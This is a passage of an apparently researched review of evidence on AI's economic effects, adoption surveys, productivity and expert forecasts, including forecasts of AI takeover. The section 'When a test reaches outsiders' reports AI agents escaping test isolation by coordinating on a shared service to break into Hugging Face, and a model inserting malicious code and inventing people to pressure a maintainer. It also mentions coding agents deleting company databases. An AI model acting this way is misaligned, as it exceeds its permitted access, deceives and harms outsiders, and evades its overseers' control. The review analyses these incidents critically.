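The job was also unusually well suited to AI. The old program defined what the new one had to do, a test suite with more than a million checks could run on either version, and one person could decide to accept the result. In the supplier example, the equivalent would be a company where the analysis took nearly all of the 20 days. Even so, Anthropic took another 34 days, about three times as long as the rewriting, to release a public version of its coding tool Claude Code that used the new Bun. The developer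 Simon Willison found signs of the new Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, so it was in actual use (Willison, 2026).

The rewrite shows that AI can help with more than small pieces of a large program. It is weaker evidence about new products, where there is no old version to copy and people may disagree about what to build.

### Whether AI is replacing software engineers

A month after the Bun rewrite, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, compared software work to a sandwich. People decide what to build, write the code, and then test, deliver and take responsibility for it. AI has shrunk the middle layer, writing the code, to almost nothing, but they expect the outer layers to keep people busy however good AI becomes. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases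 of finished software.

They also examined job cuts that the press or the companies themselves had linked to AI. Block, a payments company, blamed AI for 4,000 job losses, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap named AI as the main reason for cutting about 1,000 jobs after an investor had campaigned for lower costs. When newspapers linked 3,000 cuts at the software company Intuit to AI, its chief executive denied any connection. New York State asks companies to tick a box on notices of mass layoffs if AI is a cause. By late May 2026 only one had done so, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers.

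This is good evidence that some executives use AI as an excuse. It is weaker evidence on whether AI reduces employment, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that companies save labour mainly by hiring fewer people. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

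A 30% rise in releases is also sizeable. If companies wanted no more software than before, they could produce it with 23% fewer engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that cheaper software greatly increases demand for it, as has happened since the 1950s. They may be right, but in that case engineers keep their jobs because demand grows, and the sandwich matters less than it first appears to.

The Bun rewrite raises a doubt about the bottom layer too. No person could have read a million lines properly in 11 days, so Sumner relied on the tests and on copies of Claude that checked each other. Ethan Mollick's *Agency and agents* (2026) describes StrongDM, a company where people decide what to build but aren't allowed to write or review the code. Narayanan and Kapoor think such practices would be reckless for important software while AI is so unreliable, though that judgement is about today's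 models and could change. They add that society can choose to keep people accountable by law even if AI no longer needs the supervision. If so, some remaining jobs will exist because people want a human to answer for the result.

They similarly argue that as AI takes over simpler decisions, people move up to harder ones, and that there is no limit to how complex software can become. But the harder decisions may need fewer people.

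### The garbage can and the bitter lesson

An organisation that wants to redesign its work first has to know how the work gets done. In *The bitter lesson versus the garbage*, Mollick (2025) retells a study by Ruthanne Huising of teams that mapped their own companies' processes. The teams found duplicated effort, work that produced things nobody used, and semi-official ways of getting round the rules. One chief executive put his head on the table when he saw the finished map.

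Organisation theorists describe some organisations with a "garbage can" model, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers meet partly by chance. Ordinary automation works badly in these organisations because programmers need clear rules to work from. If AI also needs clear rules, a company will have to spend months finding out what it does before it can hand much of its work over to AI.

Mollick contrasts this with what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson". Researchers kept trying to build human knowledge into AI, but general methods that used more computing power, such as the self-play behind AlphaZero, kept outperforming their systems. Mollick suggests that the same may happen with office work. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent by rewarding good results, such as a spreadsheet that works, without prescribing the steps. If that is enough, a company has to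 define what a good sales report is, but it can let AI work out how to produce one instead of mapping its own processes.

Mollick leaves open which side will win, and the answer probably varies by kind of work. Bun strongly supports the bitter lesson because its tests defined success exactly. Epic's first sepsis tool is a warning because it also learned from recorded outcomes, but those records described what clinicians had done and billed. A training signal cannot settle which outcome to aim for in a lawsuit, because the two sides want opposite ones.

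Approvals are harder still. If the company with the 20-day process trains AI to get suppliers approved quickly, the AI may learn to leave out whatever makes the legal department hesitate, which would speed up approval but defeat its purpose. A step that looks useless can also have a good reason that everyone has forgotten. To judge the results properly, the company would have to count the frauds it avoided, which are rare and may take years to appear. Mapping the process may be the quicker way to learn what each signature is for.

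### When a test reaches outsiders

Twice in 2026, AI systems being tested affected people outside the test. In the security test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI put AI agents in separate, closed environments and gave them hacking problems, some of them impossible. According to Mollick, the agents found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared service for downloading software, and hundreds of them then joined in breaking into Hugging Face to look for answers. In the other case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking challenge and internet access. The model tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but no harm resulted.

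Mollick notes that both tests used models without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. Sceptics can fairly call the incidents failures of management, as Riemer and Peter do with the first. OpenAI had already wiped the agents' message board once without realising what it was, while rebuilding the service for another reason. The British researchers had chosen to connect their model to the internet. The agents in the OpenAI test had no way to ask a person for help or permission.

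People who worry more about AI draw a different conclusion from the same facts. Hugging Face had not agreed to use OpenAI's agents, and the maintainer of the software project had not agreed to use Anthropic's model, so slow adoption did not protect them. Both readings can be true, because a badly managed test can harm outsiders immediately. Calling the problem one of management is not very reassuring, because a leading AI company and a specialist government institute were in charge.

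Mollick wants agents to ask a person before they spend money, contact outsiders or open sensitive material. He learned this from a small mistake, when an agent emailed a colleague using a permission he had granted and forgotten. Such rules bring back some of the waiting that companies hope AI will remove. In the supplier example, the company can safely cut the days a file waits to be read, but it should be more careful about cutting the reading itself.

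In their June essay, written before the Hugging Face break-in, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed coding agents that had deleted companies' databases. They argued that such stories spread because they are unusual, and that they teach other developers to be careful. This may be true, but a story's popularity doesn't show how often such deletions happen, and a company that loses data has good reasons to keep quiet about it.

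Reports of success are just as selective. Sumner's employer sells the model that rewrote Bun, SimonMed was promoting its own research, and few companies publish an account of an AI project they abandoned. Researchers also have more reason to test a tool that hundreds of hospitals use than one that nobody bought. One case is enough to show that something can happen, but however many interesting cases people collect, they can't establish how much the average organisation gains from AI or how often AI does damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is especially important to measure whether people across the economy are increasingly leaving AI poorly supervised on work where mistakes are serious, but that figure is missing.

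## Surveys and statistics on adoption, productivity and jobs

Surveys and official statistics can describe the average organisation, which case reports cannot, but their figures differ widely even on how many organisations use AI. Around the end of 2025, one survey found that 18% of American businesses used AI, and another found 78%.

### How many businesses use AI

The lower figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the US Census Bureau questions a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper on the survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. Overall use then stayed between 17% and 20% until early May, according to the Census Bureau's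 *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI in producing goods or services and began asking whether it used AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write job advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) obtained the higher figure in *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper. They surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries through the regular business panels of the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Executives ticked the technologies their firm used on a list that ran from text generation to robotics and autonomous vehicles. A list reminds people of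 uses they might otherwise forget, and this one covered much more than chatbots. Only 41% of the firms used language models to generate text.

Employees can also use a chatbot without telling anyone. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the business surveys with a survey of individuals, 41% of whom used generative AI for work.

| Source | Who answered, and when | What counted as use | Share |
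|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses, December 2025 to May 2026 | AI in any business function | 17–20% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives, November 2025 to January 2026 | Any technology on a broad list | US 78%, UK 71%, Germany 65%, Australia 59% |
| Allen | US individuals, November 2025 | Generative AI for work | 41% |

A trend within one survey is more reliable than a comparison between two. In the Bank of England's panel, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the end of the year. But a firm counts as a user however little it uses AI. The executives surveyed personally used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

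### Effects on productivity and pay

Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives how AI had affected their firms over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported none on sales per employee, the survey's measure of productivity. The average productivity gain was 0.29%, a rough figure because the researchers counted every small effect as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%.

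Over the next three years, the same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, about five times as much, and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expect a productivity gain of about 2.3%. Executives in these panels have a good record of forecasting their firms' sales and staff numbers a year ahead, but those forecasts did not depend on a technology that changes this quickly. They may also misjudge what AI has already done. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that measured gains lagged behind the gains the executives perceived.

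In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should have early effects, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, so their pay figures did not depend on workers' impressions. They then compared how pay changed after ChatGPT's release for chatbot users and similar non-users. For example, if users' pay had risen by 6% and non-users' by 5%, they would have put the effect at one percentage point.

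The estimated effects on pay and hours were both about zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. An earlier version of the study, which FlowingData (2025) summarised, had ruled out effects above 1%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those whose employers encouraged chatbot use.

Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of the job. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. But people who change jobs often get a rise anyway, and too few users switched to affect average earnings.

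A worker who finishes a report in half the time may still earn the same salary, while the employer or the customer gets the benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check this, because their data on firms' revenue ended in 2022. Their comparison of users with non-users would also miss any effect the two groups shared. If chatbots lowered the going rate for all journalists, both groups' pay would fall together and the difference between them would stay at zero. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, compared whole occupations and found that, after ChatGPT came out, earnings rose in those most exposed to AI. That comparison can pick up shared effects, but also anything else that happened to those occupations.

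### Do 95% of company AI pilots fail?

A much bleaker figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab released in July 2025. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes two versions of the claim. One is that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI, and the other is that 5% of "integrated AI pilots" produce millions in value while the rest have no measurable effect on profit and loss. These claims differ because an organisation can run many pilots. An early press report (Estrada, 2025) gave a third version, that about 5% of pilots achieve rapid revenue growth. Investors took the report as a verdict on AI as a whole and sold shares, although Fortune (2025) pointed out that the research did not quite support that reading.

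Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) traces the study's 95% failure figure to a single chart about "task-specific" tools, meaning AI systems for one job. The chart gives no sample sizes. It also shows that 40% of companies had put general-purpose language models into use, which doesn't fit a 95% failure rate.

The failure rate implied by the 5% depends on what it is a share of. If 20 out of 100 companies try a task-specific tool and five keep it, 95% of the companies have no such tool, but only 75% of the pilots have failed, because the other 80 companies never ran one.

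The sample was also small and far from random. Tim Sanders, a critic of the report, counts 52 interviews, 150 survey responses from people at four conferences, and a review of 300 projects that companies had announced. Five per cent of 52 is two or three organisations. The standard of success was demanding, since a tool that saves each employee an hour a week could easily be worth its price without visibly affecting the company's accounts.

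NANDA had an interest in the conclusion because it develops technical standards for AI agents. Sukhareva, who writes the newsletter AI Realist, notes that the report presents a common standard of this kind as the remedy. It may well be true that in early 2025 few companies got specialised tools past the trial stage while their staff happily used ordinary chatbots. But this evidence doesn't support a failure rate for company AI projects, least of all for 2026.

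### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds retraining. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the current total as about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million had that growth continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to companies hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and suspect that AI is part of the cause.

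They also name two other possible causes, rising interest rates and cutbacks by companies that had hired very heavily during the pandemic. A third possibility is the supply of workers. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) noted that the labour force had barely grown over the previous year. With few new people looking for work, a projection of employment based on the pre-2020 trend will be too high. The shortage of new workers cannot easily explain why office jobs fell while others grew, but the pandemic hiring might.

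The timing also makes it very unlikely that AI started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, and in February 2024 just 5% of businesses in the Census survey reported using AI, although the survey then used the narrower question.

In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Executives at British firms that expected AI to shrink their workforce told Yotzov and colleagues that about two-thirds of the planned reduction would come from hiring fewer people. RAISE US has little reason to play down AI's effects, since it exists to help workers adapt to them, and AP (2026) lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and Amazon among its partners.

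The evidence of harm is strongest for young workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots were not driving it. If AI were replacing young workers, the firms that use it should be hiring fewer of them. Other firms may have held back from hiring because they expected AI to take over the work later, or the Danish records may end too soon to show the effect.

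Comparing firms can instead make AI look better for jobs than it is. Semafor's *AI's impact on the economy* cites a study by the company Ramp in which businesses that adopted AI increased their workforce by 10.2% over the next two years. But businesses that were already growing may have been more likely to buy AI. A Brookings review of the research calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

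### Data centres and AI companies' revenue

AI has a clearer effect on the economy through construction. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Furman concludes that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

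These estimates measure what companies spend on AI, not what anyone produces with it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Furman left productivity out of the calculation, and describes the signs of a gain so far as "debatable and not large". The New York Fed (2026) reports that demand from AI has also raised prices over the past two years, and that consumer electronics are now getting more expensive.

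American productivity has grown faster recently, and economists disagree about why. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas sees signs of AI's effect in figures that statisticians revised sharply upwards in early 2026. Ma (2026) reports a similar view in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. National productivity figures cannot settle the disagreement because they do not separate the effect of AI from that of other changes.

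AI companies' revenue has grown rapidly. Anthropic's rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Carollo and colleagues find that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the American software industry's output.

Revenue shows how much customers will pay for AI, not how much more they produce with it. Firms may buy AI to try it out, or because a rival has it. If a law firm spends $1 million on AI and does the same work as before, the AI company's sales rise by $1 million. But statisticians subtract $1 million from the law firm's contribution to GDP, because it has used that much more of other companies' output, so total GDP doesn't change. Productivity rises only if the law firm does more or better work, or if it needs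 fewer people and they produce something elsewhere.

Customers who keep paying year after year presumably benefit, but the amounts they pay are small relative to the whole economy. A year of revenue at Anthropic's latest quarterly rate would equal about 0.2% of American GDP. Even if customers gained twice what they paid, the national figures would barely change.

### Why the measured effects are small

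In a December 2025 survey that Yotzov and colleagues report, American employees used AI at work for about 1.8 hours a week. If AI made them 50% more productive during those hours, they would do an extra 0.9 hours' worth of work, or a little over 2% of a 40-hour week. Spread over three years, that is about 0.75% a year, which normal fluctuations in productivity could easily hide. This calculation also assumes that people put all the time they save to good use, a weakness that The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out in some of the data.

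AI may add little to output. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would add no more than 0.66% over ten years, based on the share of tasks it can help with and the savings on each. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) includes a 2024 remark that makes clear he was considering the tasks that models of the time could do. Other forecasters assumed AI would take over more work and expected it to add 1.5 percentage points a year, or about 16% over the decade.

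The gains could also be real but delayed, as they were with electric motors and computers. The new tasks in Danish workplaces look like the early dip in the productivity J-curve. Some gains may never enter the statistics. For example, if a clinic gives patients clearer advice at the same price, its sales per employee stay the same.

The data may also be out of date. The Danish pay records end two months before Anthropic released Claude Code, and the executives answered their survey before any of the strongest 2026 models existed. The Remote Labor Index shows that AI has since become far better at paid freelance jobs. This explanation works well for the Danish study but less well for Furman's assessment, which dates from November 2026, and new models cannot raise productivity in firms that have not yet found a use for them.

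These explanations predict different things for the next few years.

| Explanation | Result that would support it by about 2029 |
|---|---|
| AI does little for output | Firms that have used the best models for years still do no better than similar firms, and many cut their spending on AI |
| The gains are delayed | Firms that reorganised early pull ahead, and their lead grows with the time since they reorganised |
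| The gains are unmeasured | Workers handle more cases or make fewer mistakes, but sales per employee hardly change |
| The data describe earlier models | Gains appear within months of a firm's getting a much better model, even if it has only just begun using AI |

More than one of them could be right. The most useful single result would probably come from repeating the Danish study with pay records for 2026 and 2027 and adding firms' revenue. The executives' forecast of a 1.4% gain can also be tested. If they report a gain of 0.3% again in early 2029, the case that AI does little will be much stronger. Yotzov and colleagues plan to run their survey twice a year. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) have also proposed indicators to distinguish growth that comes from investment in AI from a wider change in jobs and productivity.

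Firms choose when to adopt AI, so even good data will leave some dispute about its effects. A large company could get better evidence by giving new tools to randomly chosen offices first and comparing them with the rest.

### AI companies in the national figures

AI research could speed up a great deal without changing the national statistics. The United States has roughly 160 million workers. If 10,000 AI researchers each began to do the work of ten, the effect would be like adding 90,000 people, less than 0.06% of the workforce. Even that increase might not show up, because national accounts generally value a company's in-house research at cost, regardless of what it discovers. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with small gains in the wider economy.

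Strong national figures would not prove that AI was speeding up its own development either. Today's models could raise productivity for years as more firms learned to use them, even if no better model came out.

The wider economy affects AI companies because their customers and investors pay for the chips used in their experiments. If AI kept disappointing customers, this funding would eventually shrink. Furman estimates that an end to the data-centre boom and the loss of the related share gains would take about half a percentage point off American growth in the first year, which is far from a recession. The effect on AI companies would be much greater, because they would have to do their research with fewer new chips than planned.

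## Expert opinion and the record of past forecasts

Statistics mostly describe the AI of a year or more ago, so forecasts of what comes next have to rely partly on the judgement of people who build or study it. In November 2026 some of these people began to warn of disaster within months.

### What researchers told interviewers in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, whether companies would release systems that could do this or keep them for their own use, and what people should do about the risks.

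Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least 11 must have been both worried about automated research and sceptical of an explosion. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected AI to find the first harder.

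Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. A former company researcher replied that they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false.

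The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. They found candidates through papers on self-improving AI, workshops on related subjects, and personal contacts. One person developed the categories for the analysis, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the participants into the groups used to compare companies with universities. The interviews also predate the strongest models of 2026.

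### Forecasts of different events

In *Import AI 455*, published on 4 May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw "a likely chance (60%+)" of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor (Clark, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that he gave it a 30% chance by 2027. If he meant the end of that year, his estimates imply that a system that has not arrived by then has about a 43% chance of arriving in 2028.

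Clark argues that AI advances mainly through laborious engineering, and that models are mastering this work. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. He concedes that AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas, but thinks it may not need to. He also cites weaker results from a test in which AI adapts small models for new tasks. The best systems scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions that people had made.

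Two co-founders of Google DeepMind give dates for AGI, but they define it differently. Since 2011, Shane Legg has put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, according to *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He now applies the forecast to "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes as an agent that can do the intellectual tasks most people typically do. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50%, CNA reported in *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reported in late November that he had raised the figure to 65%.

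Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI could come in 2028 or 2029 and that he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By AGI, he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which developers train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Hassabis's AGI is close to what Legg calls full AGI, which Legg expects three to six years after the minimal kind. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's estimate would put full AGI between 2030 and 2033, later than Hassabis expects.

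Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in earlier debates, gave the starkest warning in a series of lectures in November. "There is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," he said, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He saw "material risk even within the next six to 18 months". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's more precise version, which is that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance, within a year, of superintelligence that could overthrow the government. That figure concerns what AI would be able to do. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the odds of an actual takeover at roughly even, but only if people build AI as fast and as easily as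 they can.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz quotes Kokotajlo's reaction: "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". The whole team now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

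Arvind Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in July 2026 that he expects AI's large effects on the economy and society to come "over a period of decades, not months or years".

These dates measure different things, so Clark could be right about AI research in 2028 and Narayanan right about offices and hospitals in the 2040s. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, gives separate odds for what AI can do and how widely it is used. He puts a 50% chance on AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that point. Medians do not strictly add up, but together his estimates suggest the early or mid-2040s, which is not far from the decades Narayanan expects.

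### How forecasts of rapid progress have done

In 1993, Vinge forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. That period has not ended, so his forecast could still prove correct, unlike Good's guess that it would arrive in the twentieth century. But Vinge's range spanned 25 years, and he gave no test for deciding when the event had happened.

Short-term forecasts are easier to score. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media, predicted AI's progress in 2025. Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. The median forecasts were nearly exact for two of the five benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved). The forecasts were too high for programming and too low for hacking, where respondents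 expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. Respondents also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion.

Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later, so a good record over one year does little to show whose long-term view to trust. People who expect the same scores next year can still disagree about what those scores mean for the world.

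AI 2027 made enough dated predictions to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that the measurable developments it had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged by category. Averaging all 15 separately gives 75%.

The scenario also had milestones for 2026, which can now be roughly compared with Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Fortune (2026) put the company's value at almost $1 trillion in June.

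| Milestone | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start on rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's annual revenue, 2026 | $55 billion | $68 billion |
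| Leading company's value, 2026 | $2.5 trillion | almost $1 trillion in June |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI, end of 2026 | 1.9 times | about 1.7 times in October, from METR's estimates |

This is a good record for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction, but none of these milestones tests the scenario's central claim, that AI will take over coding and then AI research during 2027.

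Kokotajlo's team has made large changes to its own estimate of that timing. In January 2026 Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported that the end of the world would come later than expected, because the team had moved its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier, mainly because agents had improved at programming faster than the team expected.

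| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | The same | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone | 2027 | 2027 |

Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but a median that moves by several years within one year depends heavily on the latest data, and another surprise could move it again. The team did not foresee the latest change either. Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to benchmark progress accelerating as it did. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timeline, had disagreed from the start, and recalled that it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected (FutureSearch, 2025).

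Ramez Naam and the AI Futures Project now disagree about whether AI 2027 is on track. The AI Futures Project calculates that if METR is right, the acceleration from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam points out that the scenario had AI reliably finishing 11-hour tasks by July 2026, but the figure in OpenAI's own research was about 15 minutes, a 44-fold gap. By November Naam put the gap at more than a hundredfold.

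The two figures are measured differently. The scenario's task lengths refer to benchmark-style software tasks, and Naam acknowledges that its authors had warned that real work might be much harder. A hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, so if the real figure doubled every four months, it would catch up in a little over two years. Between June and October, however, the real figure at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the scenario's.

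An assistant that often needs help can still speed up research, so the scenario's forecasts can hold up better on speed than on independence. Its next steps require independence, so Naam's measure is more important for 2027. If OpenAI and Anthropic still depend on human programmers at the end of that year, the scenario will have been wrong about its first decisive step, however accurate its revenue forecasts are.

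### Sceptical forecasts that failed

Sceptics have also made forecasts, though fewer of them have given dates. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi argued that progress showed no acceleration or inflection point. The paper's main chart could not have shown an inflection point, because its line of "observed" progress is what a standard formula predicts from growth in computing power. An improvement from any other cause would not appear on it.

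A second chart shows annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. Within a year, METR had measured a doubling of pace at Anthropic. El Louadi's claim that no AI had improved itself over a long period without people was better supported, and it is still true.

AI's record in mathematics has embarrassed even people who expected a great deal of it. In January 2026 Hassabis played down AI's solutions to some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes his remarks approvingly. In May, Clark could cite only 13 solutions from about 700 attempted Erdős problems, one of them mildly interesting. He called it a "weakly bearish signal" that no machine insight had outdone a famous move in a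 game of Go ten years earlier.

On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Hassabis's narrower point, that finding a great conjecture may be harder than proving one, still stands.

Andrej Karpathy changed his mind even faster. Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that Karpathy dismissed AI's output as slop in October 2025 and thought AGI was a decade away. By December, after trying new coding agents, he described programming as "being dramatically refactored". His date for AGI could still prove right, and so could Marcus's June 2026 forecast, "We won't see AGI this decade". Marcus was endorsing Hassabis's slower timeline, but Hassabis has since moved his forecast to 2028 or 2029.

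Some sceptics were right to doubt particular dates. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that prediction precise enough to be proved wrong, and judged it unlikely to come true. Very little time is now left for it to do so.

### Can anyone put a probability on catastrophe?

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10% to 30%, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor argued in July 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy, and called them "pseudo-quantification".

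Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because houses burn down every year, and engineers can estimate the chance that a bridge will fail from well-tested theory about steel. Nobody has a record of past superintelligences or a tested theory of how one would behave, so a 20% chance of catastrophe mainly expresses how worried somebody is. Nobody can check the figure either, because the world's survival would be consistent with 2%, 20% or 60%. Predicting benchmark scores is a quite different task, so success at it is weak evidence of skill at estimating this risk.

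The usual reply is that people have to decide anyway, and a government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were too small to matter. The government may not need a precise estimate to decide. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. A minister who thinks the chance is between 1% and 30% can adopt the rule without narrowing that range.

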